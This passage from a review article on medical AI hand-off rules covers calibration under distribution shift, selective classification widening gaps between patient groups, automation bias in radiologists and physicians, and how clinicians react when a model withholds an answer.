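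Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to severe miscalibration, but both symptoms can appear in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. A model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of having it, and 30 of them do. It gives the other 900 a 2.2% chance, and 20 of them do. These probabilities are accurate, but calibration error measured only on the 50 ill patients compares them with 100%, and comes to 81%. Handing off the 100 uncertain patients lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.5, because the remaining 900 all have the same score. If the model answers "no" for everyone, the handoff also cuts its error rate from 5% to 2.2%.

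The study's results therefore show that an average can look excellent while the model misses many of the patients who matter most, not that handing off made the accepted answers less accurate. In the invented example, the accepted "no" answers include 20 of the 50 ill patients. At a hospital where 20% of patients had the condition, the same rule would miss 80 of 200 ill patients, and its selective risk would rise from 2.2% to 9.7%.

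### How handing off can widen gaps between patient groups

A rule can also lower the overall error rate while raising it for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this with image and text classifiers on five datasets. In a task comparing two sentences, accepting only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a task with photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell.

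One of the five tasks was to find pleural effusions on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain an effusion with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube. It then does badly on patients with an effusion but no tube or other device, who may not have been diagnosed yet. As the threshold rose, accuracy in the worst group sometimes improved slightly and sometimes dropped.

A threshold helps a group only if the group's wrong answers tend to have low confidence. A classifier that relies on tubes will be confidently wrong when there is no tube, so a stricter threshold keeps those errors and discards some correct answers. Jones and colleagues scored each answer by its confidence, with a positive sign if it was right and a negative sign if it was wrong. If a group's scores follow a bell-shaped curve, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy if it was above 50% before any threshold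 was applied, and lowers it if it was below.

The effect can be hard to see in a hospital's totals. In this invented example, clinicians err on 4% of cases in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model answers every case | 40 (5%) | 24 (12%) | 64 (6.4%) |
| Accepted answers | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 6 (1%) | 15 (15%) | 21 (3%) |
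| Clinicians' errors on the other cases | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total errors with the rule | 14 (1.8%) | 19 (9.5%) | 33 (3.3%) |
| Errors if clinicians read every case | 32 (4%) | 8 (4%) | 40 (4%) |

The selective risk is 3%, within a 5% limit, and the hospital makes fewer errors than it did with clinicians alone. But errors in group B rise from 8 to 19. The model also hands off half of group B's cases, compared with a quarter of group A's, so group B's patients wait longer if the queue is slow.

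Whether a separate threshold would help group B depends on what causes the gap. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gaps in 133 image classifiers, 117 of them for chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients. In the two hospitals that recorded race, no chest X-ray classifier was significantly better for one race group than another at ranking films with a finding above films without it. But at the shared threshold, the groups with the most and fewest false alarms differed by a median of 12 per 100 films without the finding in one hospital and 6 in the other. This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall, and moving that group's threshold could correct it, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

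The evidence is weaker on ranking than on false alarms, because the tests at the first hospital would usually have missed an AUROC difference smaller than about 0.08. Ranking differed significantly between age groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers, so new thresholds alone couldn't close those gaps.

Comparisons between patient groups can also mislead when the data come from different hospitals. In the pooled data, one classifier raised a false alarm for pneumothorax on 34 of 100 films from Asian patients and 11 of 100 from Hispanic patients. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from the other, so some of that gap may come from differences between the hospitals.

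### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Local recalibration | Labelled local cases, often hundreds | The score can't separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Reweighting | The local frequency of the disease | The disease or the images also look different |
| Shift detection | Unlabelled local cases | A label changes meaning, or harmless differences raise alarms |
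| Group-specific thresholds | Each patient's group, and labelled cases from every group | The score ranks poorly within a group |
| Narrower use | Reliable records of scanner, view and patient type | The excluded cases are most of the work |

Local recalibration is the most dependable remedy if the hospital recertifies the threshold as well as correcting the confidence figures. It can handle any kind of shift because it uses local labels, which show what the model gets wrong at that site. However, it can't fix a confidence score that is useless to begin with. When Sinhal and colleagues fitted a flexible correction to MedGemma's confidence, it turned every figure from 95% to 100% into 41%. This was accurate on average, but no threshold could separate those answers because they all had the same score.

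Reweighting reduces the need for new labels by reusing old cases. To imitate a hospital with 20% prevalence using data from one with 1%, an analyst counts each ill patient 20 times and each healthy patient 0.81 times. The 10 missed patients in the first table then count as 200, and the estimated error among "normal" answers is 2.7%, which is correct. But the estimate depends on just 10 misses among 100 ill patients, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 1.3% to 4.7%.

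Developers can also give some patients more weight during training. Lechuga López and colleagues did this for patients with rare conditions when training MedFuse, and the model's AUROC averaged over thresholds rose from 0.705 to 0.764, while temperature scaling left it at 0.705. The gains from reweighting were rarely significant for individual conditions, and overall calibration error rose from 2.1% to 4.9%.

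Detecting a shift takes little work because it needs no diagnoses. In the first example, the model calls 10.8% of patients "abnormal" at the clinic and 26% in the emergency department, so a simple count would reveal the change but not its cause. A new scanner that cut specificity from 90% to 75% at the clinic would produce almost the same 26%. A detector that compares the images themselves may raise false alarms, because the traces that Bouaziz and colleagues found could set it off at a hospital where the model works well. An alarm is a reason to label some cases, but the threshold may no longer hold even if there is no alarm.

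Group-specific thresholds are a suitable way to address the gaps in false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found, but they multiply the labelling because each group needs its own certificate. A hospital also can't set a threshold for patients with an untreated effusion, because nobody knows who they are until someone makes the diagnosis, though it can still set one for films without a tube. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced a gap in missed disease between race groups.

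Two alternatives involve training. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to perform about equally well in every group before any hand-off, and a stricter threshold then improved accuracy in all of them. This method needs training data with group labels. PecMan, a system described in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), sends each skin image to a clinician or to a model specialised in one patient group. In one test, about 30% of the images sent to a specialised model went to the wrong group's model. This did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group.

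Narrowing the model's use requires the least statistical work. If the hospital in the two-group example accepts answers only for group A, total errors fall from 33 to 22, and clinicians read 400 cases instead of 300. Group B returns to the 4% error rate it had before. This is the best starting point for a hospital with few labels, which can widen the model's use as it gathers local evidence. However, group B gets none of the benefit, so excluding it shouldn't be a reason to stop collecting its cases.

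### A checklist for a new site

1. List how the site differs from the one where the threshold was certified, including disease frequency, scanners, X-ray views, patient groups and the wording of questions.
2. Write down what counts as a correct answer. Use the same follow-up period as the original test, and decide what an unmentioned finding means.
3. Run the model on recent consecutive cases without showing anyone its answers. Compare its coverage and its share of "abnormal" answers with the original figures, separately for each scanner.
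4. Recalculate the expected error among "normal" answers using the local disease frequency. If that alone exceeds the limit, don't use the old threshold.
5. Label a random sample of local patients, and count each patient once. Add known cases of rare, dangerous diseases to measure how many the rule would miss, but leave them out of the estimate of selective risk.
6. Certify a threshold on the random sample.
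7. Break the results down by type of answer, scanner, view, age, sex and any other group the hospital records. Give the number of patients beside each error rate, because a group with 15 patients and no errors has shown very little.
8. For each group, compare total errors under the rule with those of clinicians reading every case. Exclude any group that would do worse, or certify a separate threshold for it.
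9. Decide which changes will trigger a new check, such as a replacement scanner, a software update or a new source of referrals. Monitoring after launch has to catch the changes that nobody announces.

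## How clinicians respond to wrong answers from a model

Even a certified threshold lets some wrong answers through. Under assisted reading, the hospital relies on clinicians to catch them, so it needs to know how often clinicians correct a wrong draft and how often they accept it.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by putting a drain into the breathless man's chest because the draft reports a pneumothorax he doesn't have. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something the system didn't flag, such as a pneumothorax that the draft leaves out.

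Clinicians can also trust a model too little and reject good advice. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as agreeing with advice, and under-reliance as disagreeing with it, after little or no reflection. Few experiments can measure reflection, so most measure only how often people end up wrong.

Access to an accurate model may do little to improve physicians' diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to the language model GPT-4. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their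 first impression, or they may have written poor prompts, but the trial didn't measure which.

### Mammograms with planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

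| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, they gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

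The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the radiologists never read the mammograms without advice. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify, some of the errors would have happened anyway. A wrong category isn't always a missed cancer, since an error of one step on the scale counts as much as a larger one. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, in a test where mistakes had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but that it gives no estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

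### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Three other studies also tested people without AI, so they can separate the harm done by wrong advice from the difficulty of the cases.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to decide from 90 chest X-rays whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI and then three more times with invented AI results, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The analysis covers five radiologists and excludes a sixth, who had realized the cover story was false.

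In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues used a commercial mammography product instead of invented results. The ten readers came from the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the software's prompts, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The set deliberately included 14 cases in which the software had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

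In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Their image classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Each participant judged three of the examinations before and after seeing its output.

| Study | Wrong advice | Wrong decisions without AI | Wrong decisions with the advice |
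|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer called normal | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Normal film called abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer not flagged | 29% | 61% |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 79% | 61% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Either mistake | 37.7% | 42.5% |

Errors of omission rose sharply in both studies that measured them separately. The exact figures are uncertain because each of Bernstein's sessions included only 20 readings of four cancers that the invented AI called normal. But the increase is consistent with an older study that Bernstein and colleagues cite. When detection software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

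The two studies differ on errors of commission. False alarms misled Bernstein's radiologists, whereas Taib's readers made fewer mistakes with them than without. This may be because Bernstein's radiologists saw the word "Abnormal" on the film, while Taib's readers saw marked regions, each with a suspicion score out of 100. On one normal mammogram, the highest of the three scores was 35, and the number of readers who wrongly marked a suspicious area fell from six to two, probably because the low score reassured them.

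A reader can check a marked region quickly but has to search the whole image to find an abnormality that wasn't marked. The same should hold for a VLM's draft report. If the draft reports a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, the radiologist can look there, but to find one the draft omits, the radiologist has to search the full film.

Taib's readers searched only slightly less thoroughly when the software had missed a cancer. Eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

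The accuracy of Rainey's participants rose by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, though the fall could be due to chance. The fall was 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Participants' average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale during the study, which was reasonable because the classifier was poor. However, many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, and their unaided accuracy was only 52%, so the study is weak evidence of how radiologists would respond at a proper workstation.

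### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

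Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of the time with flawed ones.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

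Only part of that gap is automation bias. The comparison group received correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without access to ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

Fluent, confident text may make a language model's mistakes more persuasive than an image classifier's incorrect scores, but Sánchez found no direct test of this. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. The problem may therefore lie in how people use advice when they are unsure. If so, a better-written draft wouldn't remove it.

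None of these experiments planted errors in reports drafted by a VLM. Such a draft combines an image assessment, like those from the mammography software tested, with a written argument, like those from ChatGPT. Its mistakes would probably influence radiologists too, but these studies don't show how large the effect would be.

### Studies that found benefit or little bias

Experiments that plant many errors provide little evidence about whether a system helps overall, because a useful system is right most of the time. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested mammography software on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. According to RSNA, the 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the software, with no evidence of a change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

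The strongest evidence of benefit comes from the Swedish screening trial described earlier, which randomised about 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Any automation bias among the radiologists was too weak to cancel the benefit. The trial can't measure that bias, because the software also decided how many radiologists read each mammogram.

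*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for copying more directly in a trial in routine care, comparing the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and history-taking, diagnosis, tests and treatment didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, since a few harmful changes could go undetected among many ordinary notes.

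### Explanations

An explanation should let a clinician notice when a model has used the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using a model that predicted pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the model's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

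Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that models that worked correctly and gave explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points over baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reverse the drop, even though they exposed the fault. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

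Smaller studies mostly found similar results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave one group of radiologists only a suggested BI-RADS category, a second group the category and a heatmap, and a third group the category, a heatmap and a list of the features behind the suggestion. Radiologists in all three groups followed both right and wrong suggestions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

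Heatmaps can make readers less accurate. In a study by Rainey and colleagues, participants' accuracy on X-rays with an abnormality fell from 66% to 58% when they were shown a heatmap, then rose to 72% when they also saw the classifier's answer.

Marking the location of a suspected finding is more promising. In one of Bernstein's sessions, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the invented AI called a film abnormal. The radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers the AI called normal, compared with 33.0% in the equivalent session without boxes. Those cancers had no boxes, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice with the same 90 films could also explain the improvement.

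A hospital can reasonably ask a VLM to state where each finding is, because that makes a false finding easier to check. The hospital shouldn't count a written rationale as a safeguard, because a persuasive rationale could increase trust in both right and wrong answers.

### Training and warnings

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong recommendations caused harm despite 20 hours of training. The training may still have reduced that harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

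Brief warnings did little in a second experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. Before reading mammograms, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, or watched no video. The AI's suggestions influenced all four groups. Across both experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions.

Training may still help clinicians make better use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they have had AI training. That is a good reason to provide training, but hospitals have no evidence that training alone would make clinicians catch the model's mistakes reliably.

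### Reading the image first

If a radiologist reads the film before seeing the model's draft, the draft can't influence the first search. This should protect mainly against errors of omission. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite older studies in which poor detection software made mammogram reading worse when radiologists saw its marks from the start.

Newer evidence shows that a first reading without AI has both value and limits. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their first answers beside the output of BreastView 1.1.0, a commercial image-analysis product, and could change their answers.

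After seeing the software's results, the residents changed 216 of 2,230 ratings. Of these, 131 moved closer to the experts' rating and 80 moved further away. When the software reported no findings, residents lowered 67 ratings and raised only 12, so that result still affected people who had already read the images. They also became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. Exact agreement with the experts rose only slightly, from 46.6% to 47.6%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may have come from the second look alone.

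*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using PULSE, a language-model system that also searches medical literature. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case before seeing PULSE's answer, while three other specialists and three residents saw the answer from the start.

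| Order | First-choice accuracy with PULSE | Correlation with PULSE's right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, own diagnosis first | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Specialists, PULSE from the start | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Residents, PULSE from the start | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

PULSE considerably helped the five specialists who diagnosed first. They had averaged 34.6% unaided, and they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes. But their final answers were right and wrong on much the same cases as PULSE's, more so than in the groups that saw its answer immediately, so committing to an answer first didn't keep their final judgement independent. The groups were small and contained different people, and the researchers didn't randomise the order, so we can't conclude from the table that diagnosing first causes more agreement.

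A clinician who reads the image before seeing the model's draft loses much of the time that the draft would save. Reading first makes most sense when a missed finding is dangerous and a full search is quick, as with a pneumothorax on an emergency chest X-ray. The software should record the clinician's first answer so that the hospital can count how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the draft.

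### Showing uncertainty and hiding doubtful answers

Dratsch has suggested showing clinicians the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. This can help only if the probability is lower when the model is wrong. Rainey's classifier gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. A VLM's stated confidence can be just as uninformative, as Gemma-4-12B's was on brain MRI, and might lead clinicians to accept a mistake.

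A study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting replaced the number with three zones (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). The system labels each mammography prediction as a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or uncertain, in which case the radiologist should rely on their own assessment.

Mean sensitivity was 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Negative readings were correct 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% of the time, respectively. Nearly all negative readings are correct in ordinary screening, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers. Specificity and overall AUC didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear how far the zones improved radiologists' ability to tell cancers from normal tissue.

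The study measured the accuracy of assisted reading, which depends on clinicians' behaviour. However, Hall does not report how often radiologists followed a wrong prediction, how often they rejected a right one, or how many took part. The title's suggestion that the method might reduce automation bias therefore remains untested. The researchers call for larger reader studies.

The uncertain zone is close to hiding the model's answer. Explanations, training and confidence figures all depend on the clinician recognising wrong advice, whereas hiding the answer removes the advice. It also removes good drafts, and clinicians may misread a missing answer. Most importantly, it can't remove confident mistakes. If a model misses a pneumothorax with a confidence score of 0.99, the clinician will still see the draft, and showing it implies that the system endorses it.

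### Whether the record is kept

Dratsch also proposes making clinicians feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability can make clinicians more likely to follow a wrong AI result if the patient's file keeps that result. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the hospital would save the AI results and in another that it would delete them. When the AI called a normal film abnormal, the radiologists wrongly ordered follow-up in 86.0% of readings if they thought the result would be saved and 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted. They also missed more cancers when they expected the result to be saved (33.0% compared with 26.7%), though that difference could be due to chance.

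The researchers suspect that clinicians feel legally safer agreeing with a recorded AI result. The hospital needs the drafts to investigate errors, so deleting them would be a poor solution. It could instead make disagreement normal by recording a short reason for each correction and never treating a correction as a fault in itself. This precaution is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

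### What a clinician's review is worth

A model's wrong draft can lead a clinician to make the same mistake, so the two are not independent checks. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer, the model misses 60 of them, and radiologists reading alone would miss 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, radiologists would miss about two of the model's 60. If wrong drafts led them to miss a third of those 60, as in the worst of Bernstein's sessions, they would miss 20.

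The drafts also help with the other 940 cancers. If radiologists miss only 1% of those, the total is about 29 missed cancers, which is fewer than the 40 they would miss alone but well above the 11 that an independent check would leave. If the model missed 100 cancers instead of 60, the total would be about 42, and the radiologists would do better without it. Assisted reading can therefore become harmful at a hospital where the model performs worse than expected, even though a radiologist still reads every film.

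Clinicians' and models' mistakes aren't independent even without automation bias, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. Before seeing any of the software's prompts, Taib's readers missed 29% of the cancers it had missed. A hospital that multiplies the model's error rate by the clinician's will underestimate how many cancers both miss, and it shouldn't accept more errors from the model just because a clinician signs every report.

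Clinicians may also become worse at catching a model's mistakes over time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before and the three months after, and other changes could explain the drop. But if routine use of AI does weaken clinicians' ability to work without it, a hospital that relies on them to catch the model's mistakes will need them to keep reading some cases unaided.

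## How clinicians respond when the model withholds its answer

Withholding a doubtful answer keeps clinicians from following it, but they still have to make the decision. Most studies of this approach assume that clinicians who know the model has abstained will decide as they would without the model. Researchers can then estimate the benefit without a new experiment by using recorded unaided readings for cases where the model abstains. The CoDoC results on UK mammograms, described earlier, depend on this assumption.

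In an experiment on torn knee ligaments, 40 clinicians read 200 MRI scans with and without an AI image classifier's diagnosis. Seeing the diagnosis led them to correct 833 of their 8,000 readings, but it misled them in another 132 that they had gotten right on their own. The researchers found that the classifier was more likely to mislead than to correct when its score fell in a middle range, as it did for 16 scans. To estimate the effect of withholding the diagnosis for those scans, they replaced the assisted readings with the same clinicians' unaided ones. By this estimate, misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77 and corrected readings from 833 to 806. However, no clinician in the study read a scan knowing that the classifier had withheld its diagnosis.

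Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also simulated the clinicians' reactions. The simulated emergency doctors accepted only warnings that a patient was worse off than they had thought. They accepted all of these warnings for some patients, such as the elderly, and one in five for the rest. Hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong gave better results than the doctors alone, provided the prediction model was better than the doctors. Brown and colleagues say researchers still need to study how hiding predictions affects clinicians' trust and decisions.

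### A test with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. They worked through written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. For each condition, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to treat it.

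Every clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI combined a chest X-ray classifier with a model that used the patient's records, so it wasn't a vision-language model. It gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, the software replaced each wrong score with the message "the model defers to you".

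The table covers only the 28 of 135 predictions that the software could withhold. A false negative is a patient with the condition whom the clinician doesn't treat or diagnose. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from clinicians working alone.

| | Clinicians alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
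| Treatment, false negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Treatment, false positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnosis, accuracy | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Withholding the model's wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. When a patient had the condition, the withheld prediction was nearly always a wrong "unlikely". Clinicians left about as many of these patients untreated when they saw "the model defers to you" as when they saw the wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

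The evidence for this harm is weaker than the treatment figures suggest. Diagnostic accuracy, the outcome the researchers had named in advance, recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the changes. The researchers also compared each AI group only with unaided work, so the apparent recovery in treatment accuracy from 50% to 55% could be due to chance. Still, false negatives rose for both treatment and diagnosis, so the usual assumption is unsafe.

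Withholding some predictions may still have worked best overall. Both AI groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right. Treatment accuracy on these was 76% for clinicians alone, 81% for those who saw every prediction and 83% for those with some withheld. Weighted by the number of predictions, accuracy across all 135 was roughly 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively.

That 77% is close to a best case, because Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about one in ten of those predictions was right. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the hand-off rule. A real rule can rely only on a confidence score, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show clinicians some confident mistakes.

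The researchers also compared subgroups but did not test for significance because the groups were too small. With predictions withheld, untreated cases rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used AI decision support in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Experience with AI may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians. The increase was similar for physicians (11 percentage points) and staff with shorter training, such as nurse practitioners (10 points).

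### When a notice helps

An earlier experiment found that telling people that a model had abstained improved their decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a classifier had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. The classifier's answer was right for half of the photographs.

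| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The classifier deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's answer | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) The notice may have helped because people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. The classifier's answer reduced accuracy because its mistakes lowered accuracy more than its correct answers raised it. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other messages.

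This experiment had only one question, so when the classifier abstained without showing its answer, participants saw nothing else from it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study still saw scores for the other conditions. Handing off a whole X-ray differs from abstaining on a single finding in the same way. The two studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so comparing them can't show that partial abstention caused the undertreatment. The results are still a reason for a hospital to test partial abstention separately, even if handing off whole cases works well.

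### Two explanations for the missed treatments

One explanation is that clinicians interpret a withheld answer as "no disease". Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by having clinicians confirm, before seeing any deferrals, that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The clinicians may have forgotten this, or ticked the right box without understanding it.

If this were the whole explanation, clinicians should also have raised fewer false alarms than when they worked alone. They raised fewer in their diagnoses (21% compared with 28%, a difference that wasn't significant), but not in their treatment decisions (41% compared with 40%).

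The other explanation is that the visible predictions drew attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees a score of 90 for heart failure can already explain the patient's breathlessness, and so sees less need to diagnose pneumonia as well. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If clinicians misread the model's silence, clearer wording could fix the problem, but it would help less if another finding distracts them. In that case, the system would have to hide its other findings until the clinician had answered the question the model left open.

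Abstentions can also change how people treat the answers they see. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 members of the public made eight financial decisions with AI advice. For about half of them, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those who had seen abstentions accepted the AI's later advice, compared with 38% of those whose AI always gave advice. Among the others, acceptance was 68% with abstentions and 73% without, a difference that could be chance.

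Every piece of advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. Radiologists also consider themselves experts. If they react the same way, withholding doubtful drafts could make them use good drafts more, but also make them more willing to accept a wrong draft that the model rated as confident.

### How a hand-off queue differs from ordinary work

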